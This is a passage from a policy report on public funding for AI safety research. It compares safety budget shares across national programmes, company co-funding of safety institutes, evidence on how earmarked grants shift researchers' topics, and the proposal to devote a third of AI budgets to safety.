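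The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA, CAISI and NSF to work together on the subjects that AI Forge now covers, but it included no budget for the work.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is much larger. Through it, the Department of Energy wants to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research. In December 2025 the department announced investments of over $320 million, about 32 times CAISI's limit for 2024. The two figures come from different years. The $320 million also leaves out most of the cost of the laboratories' existing supercomputers, and CAISI's budget leaves out safety research at DARPA and NSF. The 3 per cent ratio between the two figures is therefore not the share of the whole government's AI spending that goes to safety.

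India's figures are the easiest to compare because they come from a single budget. In March 2024 the government approved 103.7 billion rupees over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. It allocated 45.6 billion (44 per cent) to computing and 205 million (0.2 per cent) to Safe and Trusted AI. The latter covers more than robustness, as its first eight projects included work on bias, privacy and the auditing of algorithms.

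A low ratio does not by itself show neglect, because processors are expensive, while researchers can test a model on a fairly small budget and could also run safety experiments at India's computing centres. But 205 million rupees was only about $2.5 million at the time, or roughly half a million dollars a year.

### What companies provide

These bodies depend on companies most directly for access to models. A British minister told Parliament in February 2025 that partnerships with leading AI companies let the government test new capabilities and risks (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Testing a model before release can reveal a danger while the company still has time to fix it. Testers may learn more if the company switches off safeguards that would hide what the model can do.

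The British institute began without legal power to demand a model, so a company could decide which version to provide and for how long. An institute in that position has some reason to avoid offending the companies it tests. It has more freedom with open-weight models, because it can download them without asking. The minister said the British institute would test both open and closed models, wherever they came from.

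Companies also fund the Alignment Project, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that OpenAI said its money would not affect which projects won, and that the institute oversees the selection. As with Amazon's money for NSF, this protects individual decisions but does not settle who chooses the subject. OpenAI needs better alignment methods for its own products, so its interests overlap with the public's more than Amazon's did in research on bias. They overlap less on questions such as whether a company should delay releasing a model.

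OpenAI and Anthropic offered Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, up to twice the lab's £100 million of public money. The credits probably cost the companies less than their stated value. If running the models costs 40 per cent of the price, for example, £200 million in credits costs £80 million. The lab cannot use the credits to pay staff or buy a rival's model, and it may struggle to switch once its software depends on these two suppliers. The government will also accept a large gift from companies whose models its institute tests.

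People also move between AI companies and public institutes. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People with that experience know where to look for problems that outsiders would miss, but public bodies with budgets fixed years ahead may struggle to keep them when companies can pay far more.

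## The programmes compared

The table sets nine public programmes side by side. "No figure" means that the published accounts do not support even a rough estimate.

| Programme | Years | Total money | What safety meant | Safety share and method | Co-funding terms | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–93 | 54 billion yen | Correctness through logic | No figure | State paid for research; firms lent staff | KLIC, used in university teaching |
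| Strategic Computing, US | 1983–93 | $1 billion | Machines that adapt to the unexpected | No figure | None; firms worked under contract | Useful naval command software |
| Alvey, Britain | 1983–88 | £333 million | Reliability and proof, in a separate software field | At least 0.4% of public money (two known grants) | Firms paid half of their costs | Ways to check reliability predictions |
| Horizon 2020, EU | 2014–20 | No agreed figure for AI | Dependable robots, then trustworthy AI | 5–7% of the main 2020 calls (adding up calls) | Industry promised €2.1 billion in robotics; no common check | Robot safety tests, an online handbook |
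| ECSEL, EU | From 2014 | €4.0 billion planned, not only for AI | Evidence for certifying products | Just under 3% (three known projects) | Firms to pay about 41% | A platform for safety evidence |
| DARPA's assurance work, US | From 2012 | $1.6 billion for AI, 2018–20 | Proof, explanation, resistance to attack | 9% (budget lines) | No figure | Verification tools reused on satellites and trucks |
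| NSF's computing directorate, US | 2018–22 | $344 million for AI in 2021 | Robustness | About 6% (sampled grants) | Partners paid half of one small programme and a quarter of another | No figure |
| AI Opportunities Action Plan, Britain | 2026–30 | £2 billion | Tests of powerful models | 12% (planned budget) | Companies add money and access to models | Too early |
| IndiaAI Mission | From 2024 | 103.7 billion rupees | Bias, privacy, auditing and robustness | 0.2% (approved budget) | No figure | Too early |

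These shares cannot be used to rank the programmes. The figures for Alvey and ECSEL are minimums, because they count only a few projects with known costs, and the British and Indian figures are planned shares. The figures for Horizon 2020, NSF and DARPA all fall between 5 and 9 per cent, but they come from different methods and each could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Goal, by-product or separate programme

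In the 1980s, Japan and DARPA both expected better AI to be more dependable. Neither had a budget line for checking whether it was, and the evidence they left consists mostly of demonstrations.

Alvey's software engineering field, DARPA's programmes since 2012, NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and the British institute all gave safety its own staff or money. One of these, DARPA's HACMS, produced the strongest result in any of the nine programmes. Hackers took over a drone before the work began and failed to do so afterwards. But HACMS dealt with ordinary software, which is easier to verify than a neural network, so the separate budget may not have been the main reason it succeeded. Separation can also isolate safety work. Alvey funded good research on reliability, but little of it seems to have reached the programme's AI projects.

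The European Commission tried a third approach in 2019, when it made trustworthiness a goal for every AI and robotics project. Such a goal is easy to add to a call, and applicants could often meet it without changing their research much. ECSEL's partners had a stronger reason to work on safety, because their products needed certification. A general goal seems to work best when someone outside the programme can reject the product.

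### How far an earmark moves researchers

A separate programme also needs good applicants, and most experienced researchers already have a subject. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated what it takes to get researchers to change subject, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Most NIH applicants choose their own topic, but the agency also issues calls with money reserved for stated topics. Its staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where NIH has no active grants.

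Myers compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier papers, giving extra weight to rare terms that appeared in both. This produced 20.2 million scientist-call pairs, and the scientist applied in about 1 in 1,800 of them. Myers then estimated how the chance of applying changed with similarity and with the money on offer, allowing for the extra competition that a larger call attracts.

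Similarity to past work mattered far more than money in scientists' choice of their next project. A scientist would need roughly four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from their past work. Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a 40 per cent chance of $1 million is four times as much as a 20 per cent chance of $500,000. For a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys, a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys is close to its past work, while a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses is much further from it.

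In the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) put the elasticity of research direction with respect to expected funding at about 0.1, so 10 per cent more expected funding shifts the direction of research by about 1 per cent. The results also favour earmarks, since scientists who won targeted grants tended to stay with their new direction and published at least as much as winners of open grants. Myers warns that these findings apply to calls on the scale NIH used at the time, which was small compared with its open competitions.

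NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme fits this pattern, since most of its first projects were in robotics, control and similar fields, where researchers already had suitable methods. The programme probably shifted control engineers' work slightly towards AI safety but didn't change what most language model specialists worked on.

AI researchers may find it easier to change subject than biologists, who often depend on laboratory equipment that costs over $100,000 per item. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the number of papers on large language models grew by 886 per cent between 2019 and 2024. Researchers can evidently change subject fast when a technical breakthrough and commercial demand both favour the new one. An earmark offers only money, so it will probably work much more slowly.

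### Did the share rise, or only the vocabulary?

The spending records are not enough to settle this. FAS's samples were too small to show a moderate trend, DARPA's assurance budget grew alongside the rest of its AI spending, and the European estimates depend on arbitrary divisions. The wording of the calls, however, certainly changed.

Counts of papers provide an independent check. The latest edition of ETO's *Research Almanac*, updated in August 2026, covers English-language papers from 2019 to 2024. The shares below are the counts in ETO's *AI safety* divided by ETO's counts for all AI research. The last column compares the growth of safety papers with that of all AI papers. For example, the number of American safety papers grew by 66 per cent and the number of all American AI papers by 35 per cent, so the safety share rose by a factor of 1.66/1.35, or about 1.2.

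| Country | Safety papers | All AI papers | Safety share | Share in 2024 relative to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 1.2 times |
| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% | 1.7 times |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | 1.5 times |
| Japan | 931 | 57,389 | 1.6% | 2.0 times |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 2.1 times |

The same calculation gives a share of about 3 per cent worldwide. In the FAS count, the categories closest to ETO's definition are robustness, interpretability and fairness, which together received about 10 per cent of the AI money in NSF's computing directorate. That is roughly twice the American share of papers. NSF may favour this research more than other funders do, or FAS may have labelled grants more generously than ETO labelled papers. Both methods put safety research at a small fraction of the total.

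The growth is harder to trust than the level. ETO trained its classifier on labels from simple rules, which used keywords and other clues such as the year of publication. If a rule treats newer papers as more likely to concern safety, it will create some growth by itself, and the use of keywords also changes with fashion. Comparing editions doesn't show a clear rise either. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* gave a share of 5 per cent for American papers from 2017 to 2021, slightly above the current 4.5 per cent, while the worldwide share rose from 2 to 3 per cent. ETO has since changed its underlying data, so these differences may not reflect any real change.

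When researchers change their vocabulary, the substance of their work can change too. In early 2025 the US government released a list of undesirable words. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) found in *Science under Threat* that economists at universities relying heavily on NSF money then sharply reduced their use of these words, especially those on gender, race and the environment. In a later abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A natural experiment in economics* (2026), they reported that the content of the papers had changed as well as the wording.

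This suggests that researchers do more than relabel their work in response to funders. But the economists were dropping subjects, which is easier than learning new ones. Together with Myers's results, their response suggests that a government can discourage a line of research much faster than it can build one up.

### Did industry money narrow the work?

Neither the Fifth Generation project nor Strategic Computing asked firms for research money, but neither had a safety budget, so the absence of industry money was not enough to produce safety research. In ECSEL, firms that paid part of the cost joined large verification projects, mostly on products that need certification. Across the nine programmes, industry money seems to have influenced which risks researchers studied more than whether they studied safety.

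However, the nine programmes have different subjects, so comparing them makes a poor experiment. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) gives better evidence on what happens when companies replace the government as funders. It opens with DARPA, which cut its funding for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million in 2004. One reason the government gave was that companies were paying for more university research.

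Babina and colleagues followed about 18,000 people who worked on research grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. They looked for narrow fields in which federal funding dropped by at least 40 per cent and later recovered. They compared researchers in those fields, before and after the cut, with researchers whose fields had no such cut. Because the cuts were temporary, they probably reflected budget politics and not a field running out of ideas. As a check, Babina and colleagues confirmed that patents and new companies in the same areas of the wider economy did not change.

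After a cut, researchers' total funding fell by 14 per cent. In fields that attract private money, private funding rose by 29 per cent. The results of the research changed too:

- The chance of being an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, from a low base of around 2 in 1,000 a year.
- The chance of founding a high-tech company fell by about 80 per cent.
- Publications fell by about 15 per cent, with the losses concentrated in basic and highly cited research.

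The overall drop in publications loses statistical significance if the analysis allows for similar outcomes among researchers in the same department or field, although the drop in basic and highly cited papers remains significant. The change in ownership is clearer. When a company owned one of the patents, it had also funded the research in over 40 per cent of cases, compared with 1.6 per cent if patents had gone to funders at random.

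This matters for safety because a method of detecting failures is most useful when every developer can use it. A government that leaves such research to companies can expect more of it to be privately controlled. But the study mainly covers the loss of public money, and its publication data come from a medical research database. It is less informative about co-funding, where a company adds to a public grant. NSF required researchers in the programme it shared with Amazon to release their code, so grant terms can keep some of the work public.

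The evidence that working with companies affects AI researchers' choice of subjects is suggestive. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that companies concentrated on a narrower set of techniques than universities did, such as computer vision and language processing. Elite American universities that often worked with companies also had comparatively narrow interests. The collaboration may not be the cause, though, because companies may prefer partners who already share their interests.

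A company may also influence more than the choice of topics. Social Science Space's *Academic Funding* (2019), by researchers who had reviewed studies of corporate influence, concluded that sponsors in industries such as tobacco steer research towards questions that emphasise the benefits of their products and play down the harms. AI companies' interests are more mixed, as Amazon's were in fairness research, because customers will pay for a robust product.

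Public funders can still do a lot to counter such effects. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined acknowledgements in papers at ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers funded by industry rose to 11 per cent in 2020 and fell to 9 per cent in 2022, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51 per cent of papers between 2018 and 2022. The method understates companies' role because it misses work they pay for through salaries, and it cannot show who controls access to the systems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that unless outside researchers get legal protection, studies of AI in real use will have to rely on partnerships with the companies that run it.

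### The case for a fixed share

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and colleagues made the best-known proposal for a fixed share in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023). They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that many technical problems remain unsolved and that some may need breakthroughs. If research does not solve them in time, each developer has to choose between building unsafe systems and falling behind competitors who do. They also called for research on measuring dangerous abilities and defending against misuse, so that governments can act if safety methods fail.

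A fixed share of a programme's budget has an advantage over a fixed sum because it grows with the rest of the programme. XAI and Assured Autonomy, for example, became a smaller part of DARPA's budget even as their own funding grew. But a share also shrinks when the budget does. If Congress halved NSF's AI funding, a fixed share would halve its safety research too, even if companies were building AI faster than ever.

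How much the proposal would change depends on how safety is defined. A third of the AI money in NSF's computing directorate in 2021 would have been $115 million. Robustness and safety received an estimated 6 per cent of the AI money, or about $21 million, so their funding would have had to rise more than fivefold. But Bengio and colleagues also counted ethics, and FAS found that 18 per cent of the money, or about $62 million, went to projects at least partly about trustworthy AI. On that basis, spending would have had to nearly double. The proposal also needs to define the total from which the third is taken. A third of the €30 billion for Europe's gigafactories would be €10 billion, an absurd sum for safety research if the other two-thirds pay for processors. For a computing centre, it would make more sense to reserve a share of the processors' time.

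The argument also doesn't justify setting the share at a third. In principle, a funder should move money into safety until the next million does as much good there as in other AI research. Nobody has measured how much good it would do in either, so the choice of a third is a judgement about urgency.

The shares in the table are too low, because good engineers often make their systems safe without anyone labelling the work. The navy's command-centre team, for example, did careful validation without a safety budget. If 6 per cent of a programme goes to dedicated safety projects and every other project spends a tenth of its effort on robustness, the real share is over 15 per cent. But applying known methods is different from inventing new ones, a distinction NSF also made in its 2023 safety call. A team building a robot will test its camera in the rain, but it has little reason to spend three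 years working out how to verify a neural network.

Private laboratories may also be paying for safety already. In ETO's figures, safety makes up between 7 and 9 per cent of the AI papers published by IBM, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, compared with 4.5 per cent for the United States as a whole. This suggests that the companies take safety seriously, although they choose what to publish, so the figures don't measure their spending. Still, their 885 safety papers equal only about 7 per cent of the American total. Babina and colleagues found that private money replaced some of the lost federal money, which partly supports the objection, but the replacement was incomplete because the results became less open. The case for public money is therefore strongest for research that companies have reason to neglect or keep to themselves, such as independent tests and studies of harms to people who are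 not customers.

The hardest objection to answer is that there can be more money than good projects to spend it on. At $1 million a project, spending a third of the directorate's AI money on safety in 2021 would have required about 115 good projects, compared with about 21 at 6 per cent. Alvey had this problem in software engineering, where few firms had the people or the wish to do the research. But the response to the EU's 2021 call on bias in AI suggests that applicants elsewhere have been waiting for money.

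Myers's results suggest that the speed of the increase matters most. A funder that multiplied its safety budget by five in one year would have to pay high premiums to attract researchers from distant subjects, accept weaker proposals, or reward people for relabelling their existing work. If it took ten years instead, it could rely more on doctoral students, who have no established subject to abandon. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) notes that changing direction becomes very expensive once researchers have begun their careers.
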